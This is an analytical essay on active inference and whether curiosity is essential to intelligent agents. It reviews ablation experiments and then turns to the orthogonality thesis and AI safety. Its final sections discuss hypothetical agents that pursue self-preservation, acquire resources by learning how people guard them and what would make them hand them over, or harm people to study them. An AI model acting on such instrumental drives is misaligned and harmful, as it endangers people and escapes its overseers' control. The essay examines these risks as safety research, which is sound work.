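Artificial agents allow a cleaner test, since an engineer can delete one term and leave the rest unchanged. Early work seldom did this. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Dimitrije Marković and co-workers, 2021) compared active inference with Thompson sampling and with an algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus, on problems where an agent chooses among options with unknown payoffs. When the payoffs stayed fixed, active inference was inefficient in the long run. When the best option changed from time to time, it did substantially better than both other algorithms. The comparison is informative because those algorithms also explore, but they differ from active inference in more than one term.

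Tschantz and colleagues, who estimated novelty from how much their neural networks' predictions disagreed, tested exploration and performance separately. They tested exploration in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. After 100 rounds of training, the agent with the epistemic term had covered more combinations of position and speed than an otherwise identical agent that sought only reward, and more than an agent that added random noise to its actions.

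To test performance, Tschantz and colleagues used an inverted pendulum and a simulated one-legged hopper. Their agent learned both tasks in under 100 rounds, about ten times faster than a standard reinforcement learning method. But they had switched off the epistemic term because these tasks give frequent, helpful rewards, so their most impressive result came from an agent that planned with a learned model and had no curiosity.

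### Ten games with and without information gain

*AXIOM* (2025), a paper from researchers at VERSES and several universities, describes an agent that learns simple video games from their pixels. It divides each image into objects and learns how they move and interact. To choose an action, it simulates up to 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and scores them by predicted reward plus information gain. The information gain is about the parameters of its interaction model, so it is novelty in the sense used here. The designers multiply the information gain by 0.1, so one unit of reward counts as much as 10 nats.

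They also ran the agent without this term. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over ten runs, of the total reward over 10,000 steps. The last column gives the higher of the mean scores of two deep reinforcement learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3.

| Game | With information gain | Without it | Better rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −71 ± 16 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | 8 ± 19 | 14 |
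| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −7 ± 3 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −32 ± 2 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 190 ± 16 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 200 ± 20 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | 207 ± 17 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 216 ± 11 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 181 ± 72 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −43 ± 26 | −55 |

The agent scored higher without information gain in eight of the ten games. Most of the differences are modest, and the gap is larger than the standard deviation of both versions only in Cross and Drive. Even so, the table is hard to read as support for the epistemic term. Removing the term turned the agent's losses to a rival in Cross and Drive into wins, though the agent then fell behind in Bounce.

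The agent's large leads in games such as Gold and Hunt don't depend on curiosity either, since they are slightly larger without it. They must come from the rest of the design, above all from the agent's built-in assumption that the world consists of objects.

According to the paper, the term slows learning in Gold because it draws the agent to states that are informative but carry penalties. This is a real drawback of curiosity, and the total score counts every penalty the agent incurred while learning. More puzzlingly, the paper attributes the poor score in Cross to a procedure that merges similar parts of the model, which makes the agent expect less information and explore less. Turning off the merging raised the score from −68 to −34. But removing the reward for information altogether raised it to −7, the best result of any agent, so too little curiosity can hardly have been the main problem.

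The games were also a weak test of curiosity, because the designers chose tasks that people can solve within minutes and that do not depend on difficult exploration. The term might matter much more in a game where the reward comes only after a long series of unrewarded steps. The T-maze and the Reactivity Maze of Nuijten and colleagues are small tasks that require a detour for information.

### A robot that learns faster

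Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, found a large benefit. Their simulated robot looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It receives commands such as "push red pillar left", made from six verbs, six colours and five objects. The robot practised 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers then tested it on the other 120.

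The robot learned from rewards for carrying out the command, for moving unpredictably, and for curiosity. The curiosity reward measured how far each new observation moved the robot's belief about the hidden state. Tinker and colleagues removed only the curiosity reward for some robots, with ten robots in each condition.

| Condition | Rounds of training | Success on commands it had not practised |
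|---|---|---|
| With all curiosity rewards | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| Without curiosity rewards | 60,000 | 41% |
| Without curiosity rewards | 120,000 | 80.8% |

Curiosity roughly halved the training the robots needed but made little difference to what they could eventually learn. Tinker and colleagues conclude that it is "not strictly necessary" for the kind of representation the robots developed. The robots without curiosity were still rewarded for moving unpredictably, so they had a built-in reason to explore. An agent that sought only to carry out its commands might have done worse.

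Whenever a robot did something that matched a possible command, a tutor's voice named the action, even if the robot had been told to do something else. Robots rewarded for curiosity about vision, touch and arm position, but not the voice, did better than robots with no curiosity reward and worse than those rewarded for curiosity about everything. This suggests that rewarding curiosity about the voice helped by encouraging actions the tutor would name, which was useful practice for a test on commands. The information that earned the reward happened to be closely related to the task, unlike the picture in the rat's box.

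Variety of experience also mattered. When the vocabulary was smaller, with 48 commands, and robots again practised only a third of them, those with all the curiosity rewards succeeded on just 29% of the commands they hadn't practised.

These robots receive the reward after the observation and learn which actions tend to earn it. They don't estimate in advance what an action will teach them, as agents that plan with expected free energy usually do. Tinker and colleagues explain that expected free energy serves as an objective for learning what to do, not as a score for choosing the next action. A reinforcement learning engineer would call this a curiosity bonus, and the experiment supports such bonuses in general as much as it supports active inference. A conventional reinforcement learning program did much worse, but it also lacked the robots' predictive model, so the comparison doesn't settle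 which of the two the experiment supports more.

### An epistemic term that stopped exploration

Curiosity can also disappear when engineers implement the formula with neural networks. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built an agent piece by piece to find out which parts worked. The agent saw images of a square, an ellipse or a heart and could move the shape in four directions. Its task was to move squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right.

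An agent that sought only reward solved the task, as long as it usually took the action it rated best. With the epistemic term, the agent failed, pressing "down" almost every time. In another run, the researchers trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added the epistemic term at a fraction of its full weight. Even at 1%, the term sharply reduced the reward the agents collected.

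The failure comes largely from how they estimated the term. In the usual formula, epistemic value enters G as

E[ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o,π)] = −E_o D[q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π)]

Champion and colleagues replaced it with the divergence of the forecast from the later belief,

D[q(s|π) ‖ q(s|o,π)]

which is never negative, so it can only raise the score. The two expressions contain the same logarithms, but the first averages over states that go with the observation, while the second ignores the observation when it averages over states. One of the attempted derivations of G that Millidge and colleagues criticized made a similar move.

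For the rat with its 90% reliable cue, the correct term lowers the score of reading the cue by 0.368 nats, while the replacement raises it by 0.511 nats. An agent that minimizes the score with the replacement term favors actions that make its forecasts accurate and its observations uninformative.

Pressing "down" serves that aim well, because an agent that always does the same thing becomes very good at predicting the result. The experiment therefore produced a dark-room agent by accident. Repeating "down" also loses the fewest points on average of the four actions. The shape reaches the bottom somewhere between the two corners, and the gains and losses average out to zero. With any other repeated action, the trial runs out of time and the agent loses a point.

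Champion and colleagues tried three other versions of the term. One subtracts the drop in uncertainty from the expected free energy, so an agent that minimizes it should seek information, as intended. That agent's free energy stopped being a valid number partway through training, and the agent didn't solve the task. The other two versions penalize information again. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a correct epistemic term would have helped, but it shows how easily engineers can build an incurious agent from a formula supposed to guarantee curiosity.

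In small examples where they could compute everything exactly, the researchers also found a problem when the later belief in the formula comes from the agent's biased model instead of its own forecast. A fish considering an unfamiliar part of the lake expects to gain 0.368 nats of information. If it prefers deep water with a probability of 0.75, the biased version of the term is 0.311. If that probability is 0.99, the term falls to −0.77 and penalizes exploring, although the fish would still learn just as much. Champion and colleagues call this behaviour degenerate. It comes from the error in the standard approximation, which here is large enough to reverse the term's sign.

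One of their results does support curiosity. The agent that solved the task by seeking reward learned a poor model of how the shapes move. An agent that pressed buttons at random learned a much better one, because it had seen the effects of many more actions. Someone who wanted the model for other tasks would have reason to add some form of exploration, even if the agent then earned less reward.

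### Novelty without any goal

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, removed the preferences and kept the novelty. Their agent, PRIME, never receives a reward for doing a task. It aims to maximize

U = information about the model's parameters − λ × unavoidable uncertainty about the next state

The second term isn't part of standard expected free energy. They added it so that an agent with nothing left to learn would avoid noisy situations, but it can also discourage learning. At their setting of λ = 0.5, the first press of the rat's untried lever scores 0.193 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.057, while an action with a known result scores 0. An agent that followed the formula one step at a time would never press the lever. The version they tested partly remedies this by reducing the penalty when the next few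 states still look novel.

They compared it with other agents on two small grids, with 15 runs each. In Butterflies, the agent can catch randomly moving butterflies, and in Maze it can find an exit. The table gives the average catches per episode and the best success rate in the maze over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Agent | Butterflies caught | Best success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
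| Surprise minimizer | 2.71 | 1% |
| Bonus for disagreement between models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Bonus for prediction error | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

The surprise minimizer gets a reward for being in states it has visited often in the same episode. Without preferences for particular states, it behaved in the maze much as the critics' dark-room argument predicts, and almost never reached the exit. PRIME did far better, so a reward for novelty was enough to make an agent leave its corner even without a goal. But an agent given an ordinary bonus for prediction error, which has no connection with free energy, also did well in both environments.

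In practice, PRIME is close to an ordinary bonus too. It was meant to estimate novelty from the disagreement among five networks, but the networks' outputs were almost identical, and the estimate was about one ten-millionth. Nearly all the novelty came from a simpler rule based on how often the agent had taken each action in each situation. For Butterflies, a situation included the number of butterflies still alive, so each catch moved the agent into a less familiar situation. Furutanpey and Dustdar found that this was the main source of novelty, which means the agent caught butterflies partly because its designers had included that number.

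The paper's ablations cut the number of networks to one or switched off the remedy for the noise penalty. Both changes lowered the scores slightly, but neither removed the count, so the experiment does not show how PRIME would perform without novelty.

By the end of training, PRIME was reaching the maze's exit in only 4% of its recent episodes, and the other agents without a task reward were also reaching it less often than before. The agent trained on the task kept reaching the exit in 14 of its 15 runs. PRIME had gone to the exit because the exit was unfamiliar, and it had no incentive to return once it had learned the way.

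## Can an active inference agent have any goal?

If every intelligent agent has to be curious, intelligence limits what an agent can want. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

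*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a short version of the orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence and final goals are, with some caveats, "independent variables". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) discusses one caveat, that a mind able to modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid.

The thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the inference from this modest claim to the much stronger one that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship in practice. To refute the modest claim, an argument from active inference has to show that intelligent agents cannot have some large class of goals, however the agents are built.

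### The argument from curiosity

Such an argument might run:

1. Every intelligent agent chooses actions that minimize expected free energy.
2. Expected free energy always rewards information.
3. Every intelligent agent therefore values information for its own sake.
4. So no intelligent agent has wholly arbitrary final goals.

This reconstruction combines claims from several writers. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, comes close to the third line. He points out that expected free energy contains a goal-seeking and an information-seeking drive whatever the generative model is, and concludes that exploration is at least as fundamental to agency as pursuing useful outcomes. But he doesn't apply this to the orthogonality thesis.

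A forum post, *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, does attack the thesis, with a similar argument. A machine that acts on the world needs an accurate model of it, and that model has to include the machine itself. The post argues that the machine's values must therefore include keeping the model intact. It adds that the machine needs a reward for novel stimuli, because otherwise it could make its predictions accurate by shutting off its senses. One commenter replied that the author had discovered active inference.

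Another commenter objected that an accurate model can be an instrumental goal. Someone who wants to do something difficult has a reason to learn about it, even if they don't want knowledge for its own sake. The commenter conceded that this works only once the agent has some model, since it must first understand that learning would help. A designer may therefore need to give a new agent some push to explore. But random movement or built-in knowledge could provide that push, and the agent would not have to keep valuing information afterwards.

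The first premise of the reconstruction is doubtful. Minimizing variational free energy doesn't require an agent to minimize expected free energy, and the derivation from physics also fits an agent that stays in the dark on 99 out of 100 external paths. Even if the premise were true, little would follow from it, as the example of a paperclip maker shows.

### A paperclip maker that minimizes expected free energy

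Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it has made, n, up to a maximum of 1,000. If its preference strength is λ nats per paperclip, its preferred probability of having made n paperclips is proportional to e^(λn). The same method turns any utility function over a finite list of outcomes into prior preferences.

Two technical limits apply to sensible and silly goals alike. First, these probabilities would add up to infinity if the number of paperclips had no maximum, although a real agent can tell apart only finitely many numbers. Second, noisy sensors can restrict preferences about observations. Suppose a gauge shows whether the store is full and is right 90% of the time. Even if the store were always full, the gauge would read "full" only 90% of the time, so a preferred probability of 0.99 for that reading would contradict the agent's own model of the gauge. A designer can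 avoid this conflict by stating the preference in terms of the store itself.

This agent will explore in order to make paperclips. Suppose it has ten days and two machines, one that makes 100 paperclips a day and one that makes none. It must commit to one machine, but it can first spend a day reading a manual that identifies the good one. It expects 500 paperclips if it commits at once, and 900 if it reads the manual first and plans to act on what it reads. So it would read the manual even if it placed no value on information for its own sake.

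The agent is also drawn to useless information, but it gives up fewer paperclips for that information when its preference for paperclips is stronger. Suppose it can spend an hour either making 10 paperclips with a working machine or searching an archive to find out which of 1,024 equally likely stories about a medieval king is true. Finding out is worth ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats. At a preference strength of 1, the paperclips are worth 10 nats, so the agent makes them. At 0.5, they are worth only 5 nats, so it goes to the archive. At 100, it would give up at most about 0.07 of a paperclip to learn which story is true.

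At that strength, the agent leaves the machine for an hour only if it expects to gain at least 1,000 nats of information. That is about 180 bytes, far less than a photograph can hold. An agent whose model represented the world in photographic detail might still spend its time looking at things, and its designer would have to raise the preference strength further. For a model with N possible hidden states, one observation can yield at most ln N nats about the state. The agent therefore gives up at most (ln N)/λ paperclips per step for that information, and the designer can make this sacrifice as small as necessary by raising λ.

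### When is a small interest a final goal?

The designer can't remove the agent's interest in information altogether by choosing preferences about outcomes, because, as Wei shows, pragmatic value is linear in the agent's beliefs and epistemic value isn't. At even odds between two possibilities, pragmatic value is halfway between its values at the two certainties. Epistemic value is zero at both certainties and positive in between.

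Suppose we want a rat that never cares whether it looks in the box with two equally likely pictures. When it already knows which picture is inside, looking teaches it nothing, so both pictures must have the same utility as not looking. But then, when it doesn't know, looking loses no utility and gains 0.693 nats of information, so the rat prefers to look. We could prevent this by giving both pictures a utility below −0.693, but the rat would then avoid the box even when it knew what was inside. It would dislike the pictures rather than be indifferent to information.

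So an agent that minimizes expected free energy will, at any finite preference strength, sometimes give up a little of what it prefers in order to learn something it can't use. Willingness to make that trade is a reasonable test of whether an agent wants information for its own sake, so the third line of the reconstructed argument holds for this kind of agent.

The fourth line therefore makes little difference. An agent that would give up 0.07 of a paperclip for a fact about a king is still a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's thesis covers almost any final goal, and "almost" allows for an exception this small. The exception also comes from the formula. Intelligence itself doesn't require the extra interest in information, because a Bayes-optimal agent with the same utility for paperclips plans at least as well and seeks information only as a means.

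### Must an agent prefer to survive?

A defender of the argument could argue that an agent can't prefer just anything, because its preferences have to be compatible with its continued existence. *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) quotes the usual premise, that organisms must minimize variational free energy "to maintain their integrity".

This is a condition on organisms that last, but it doesn't specify how long an agent has to last or who has to maintain it. Suppose a paperclip robot has one charge left. It can use the charge to make 50 paperclips and then stop for good, or spend the first day getting to a charger and make 40 paperclips on each day after that. Over two days, recharging yields only 40 paperclips, so the robot makes its 50 and stops. Over three days, recharging yields 80, so it recharges. The robot prefers to survive only when survival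 brings more paperclips.

A designer who wants a robot to last longer can give it a preference for a charged battery. This limits the robot's preferences about its battery but not about paperclips. The robot doesn't need this preference if the designer has someone change the battery.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) centres his argument on the difference between organisms and artefacts. He traces values to autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing keeps producing its own parts. An organism can fail at this, so things can be good or bad for it, and evolution has given it internal signals that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Language models, in his view, don't maintain themselves. They produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts, and he concludes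 that they have no drive of their own to survive or compete for resources.

If that is right, the persistence reply doesn't apply to such systems, so it can't limit their goals. Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis for them too, but for a different reason. He argues that any realistic action has too many possible consequences for a computer to evaluate (the frame problem), so an intelligent system needs values to judge what is relevant. Language models absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. He thinks a machine with a separate utility function couldn't narrow down the possibilities.

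This shows at most that an intelligent agent needs some values. A goal of making paperclips also separates what is relevant (steel, electricity, machine parts) from what isn't. Language models learn from human writing because engineers train them that way, which is little evidence about what other minds could want. Heylighen also argues that the frame problem rules out a convergence on instrumental goals such as survival, but the paperclip robot arrived at self-preservation by comparing 50 with 80, without needing a complete theory of what matters.

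*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends a population-level version of the persistence argument. It accepts that reason alone can't compel a mind to adopt particular goals, but argues that among agents that persist, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, selection favours goals whose pursuit involves intelligence, keeping options open and expanding the world model.

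Selection may well favour agents that learn, but those agents need not want to learn for its own sake. Suppose one lineage of agents doubles in every generation, while another uses some of its resources to learn useless facts and grows by a factor of 1.9. If they start out equal, the first will outnumber the second 13 to 1 after 50 generations. Extra curiosity could still help a lineage grow if it prepared agents for needs their models had missed, so the outcome depends on the environment. A designer who builds one agent for one job doesn't have to consider this competition.

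### Replacing curiosity with another drive

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) examines which parts of active inference a designer could change. It separates four components that earlier papers had interwoven: approximation, inference, action selection and the objective function. It finds that an agent can form beliefs and choose actions in the same way while pursuing another intrinsic motivation in place of expected free energy. This suggests that the reward for information is not essential to the theory.

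Kiefer compares two of the alternatives with expected free energy. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and co-workers introduced in 2005, is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions A and its later observation O,

max I(A; O)

where the maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Empowerment is high when many actions are available and each has its own reliable effect. Maximum occupancy, a more recent proposal, rewards an agent for visiting as many different combinations of actions and states as it can. On each step the agent expects to earn

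αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s,a)

where the first entropy measures how varied its actions are in state s, the second measures how uncertain the next state S′ is after action a, and α and β are weights. Later steps count for less.

These drives can lead an agent to different places. Suppose it can enter one of three rooms for a single step and has no preferences among outcomes:

- The workshop has four buttons, each of which always turns on its own light.
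- The library has a sealed envelope containing one of eight equally likely pictures, and the only possible action is to open it.
- The casino has four buttons, and any of them makes a screen show one of 16 patterns at random.

With α and β both equal to 1, the drives value the rooms as follows, in nats:

| Room | Epistemic value | Empowerment | Maximum occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
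| Library | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Casino | 0 | 0 | 4.16 |

A curious agent goes to the library, an agent that seeks control goes to the workshop, and an agent that maximizes occupancy goes to the casino. The library has an occupancy score of zero because it allows only one action and the picture is already fixed. Kiefer notes that a negative β brings occupancy close to empowerment. At β = −1, the casino's score falls to −1.39 and the workshop becomes the best room. At β = 0, the default in the original occupancy experiments, the casino and the workshop tie.

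Agents with these drives also avoid death for different reasons. An empowerment maximizer avoids it because a dead agent controls nothing. An active inference agent avoids it if its prior preferences make death improbable. An occupancy maximizer avoids it because its designers model death as a state with no actions and no entropy. For example, if each later step counts for 90% of the one before, a life with four reliable actions per step is worth 13.9 nats to an occupancy maximizer, while a single last act with 1,000 possible results is worth only 6.9.

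Kiefer objects that a real body becomes more disordered when it dies. If the model included that disorder at 3 nats per step, the last act would be worth 33.9 nats, and the agent would choose it. He infers that these agents rely on a hidden constraint, the division of the world into an acting agent and everything else.

Kiefer nevertheless presents all three as versions of constrained entropy maximization. Each makes something as varied as possible within limits, such as the requirement that actions have predictable effects. He also tries to derive curiosity and control from empowerment alone, but he starts with an error. He writes the mutual information between policies and observations as the entropy of the policies minus the entropy of the observations given a policy. The first term should be the entropy of the observations. His expression gives −1.39 for the casino, but mutual information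 is never negative.

The looser comparison still holds despite this mistake. But if a single principle covers agents that go to the library, the workshop and the casino, it doesn't determine which of them an intelligent agent has to be. Someone has to choose the quantity and its limits, and that choice introduces curiosity.

### A law, a model or a tool?

A defender could answer that the free energy principle settles the choice, if it is a law that every agent obeys. But philosophers disagree about what kind of statement it is. Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright (2021), in *First principles in the life sciences*, note that writers have called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative, and they consider its epistemic status unclear. Andrews argues that the name should refer only to a model structure, a piece of mathematics that represents nothing until a scientist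 says what its symbols stand for. On this view, it is a category mistake to ask whether the principle itself is true of the brain, though a particular model built from it can be right or wrong.

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a critical post, makes a similar distinction, less sympathetically. It doesn't object to the hypothesis that part of the mammalian brain performs approximate Bayesian inference, but complains that the general principle, unlike that hypothesis, could not be false.

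Friston and his colleagues accept much of this and call the principle almost tautological. They reply that such a principle can still have consequences when combined with assumptions about physics. That is a fair defence of the method, but the known consequences don't rule out strange goals. A machine that persists while making paperclips already obeys the principle if it is a law of everything that persists. If the principle is instead a tool for building models, a modeller can use it to build the same machine.

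Treating goals as ordinary beliefs would threaten orthogonality more directly. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) uses a simple agent in a one-dimensional world to argue that some of the larger claims about active inference are overstated. It says the framework rests on an ambiguity between intention and prediction. "The robot will make 100 paperclips" can be a forecast or an order. If it were only a forecast, a more intelligent robot would correct it after making 20, and all sufficiently intelligent agents with the same evidence might end up with the same "goals".

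But an agent like this would stop trying whenever it failed. The standard models prevent that by keeping preferences in a separate table, which a designer can use to make the agent prefer paperclips.

### Does curiosity make an agent safer?

Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making" for two main reasons. A user can write the agent's goals and commitments explicitly into its world model, so that any difference in behaviour comes from a visible difference in the model. The agent is also risk-averse, which they consider crucial in applications such as robot-assisted surgery.

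Explicit goals do help, because anyone who read the paperclip maker's table of preferences could see that it includes no preferences about people. The benefit is smaller if the agent learned its preferences from examples and stored them in a neural network. A readable goal can also still be a bad one, and the table would show that the agent wants paperclips but not how it plans to get them.

Risk aversion protects against outcomes the agent itself disfavours. Suppose a surgical robot has a preferred probability of 0.9 for a successful operation and 0.1 for a failed one. One procedure succeeds 80% of the time and another 99%. The robot will see whether the operation worked, so ambiguity is zero and only risk matters. Risk is 0.044 nats for the first procedure and 0.071 for the second. The robot therefore chooses the first, which fails 20 times as often, because by this measure 80% is closer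 than 99% to the preferred 90%.

Curiosity causes this choice, because the robot learns more from a result it couldn't predict. The epistemic value is 0.500 nats for the 80% procedure and 0.056 nats for the 99% one. With preferences of 0.999 and 0.001, the scores become 0.882 and 0.014, and the robot chooses the 99% procedure. A designer who wants a reliable surgeon needs to give the robot strong preferences.

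The same figures show how curiosity could restrain a harmful goal. Suppose a paperclip maker has a harmless method that meets its target 80% of the time and a method that injures people but works 99% of the time. With the weaker preferences, it uses the harmless method because the other is too reliable, and it would just as readily pass over a method that reliable if it injured no one. If someone strengthens the preferences to make the agent more dependable, it uses the method that injures people.

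More often, curiosity would serve the harmful goal. A machine whose goal is to acquire steel would benefit from learning where people keep it, how they guard it and what would make them hand it over. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as instrumental goals that serve many final goals. Knowledge helps with all of them. Expected free energy assigns the same epistemic value to learning the code to a warehouse whether the agent intends to guard the warehouse or rob it.

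Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, ties these dangers to agency itself. He defines an agent by a balance between curiosity and empowerment, and assigns each standard instrumental goal to one or both, with resource acquisition under empowerment and self-preservation under both. He found no instrumental goal that didn't fit, but he matched them by inspection and admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". The formula also has a sign problem, because the agent minimizes a weighted sum that includes empowerment and so, with a positive weight, would try to lose control of its surroundings. If the general idea is right, though, curiosity is one of the drives that worry safety researchers and can't protect against them.

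Curiosity itself could also cause harm. If an agent's model has uncertain parameters for how people behave in a blackout, cutting the power has novelty. If the agent has no preferences about people's welfare, the harm to them doesn't count against cutting it. A curious machine might spare people for a while because they are interesting, but it might also harm them in order to study them, as a researcher fascinated by mice may still dissect them. Its interest would also fade as it learned to predict people.
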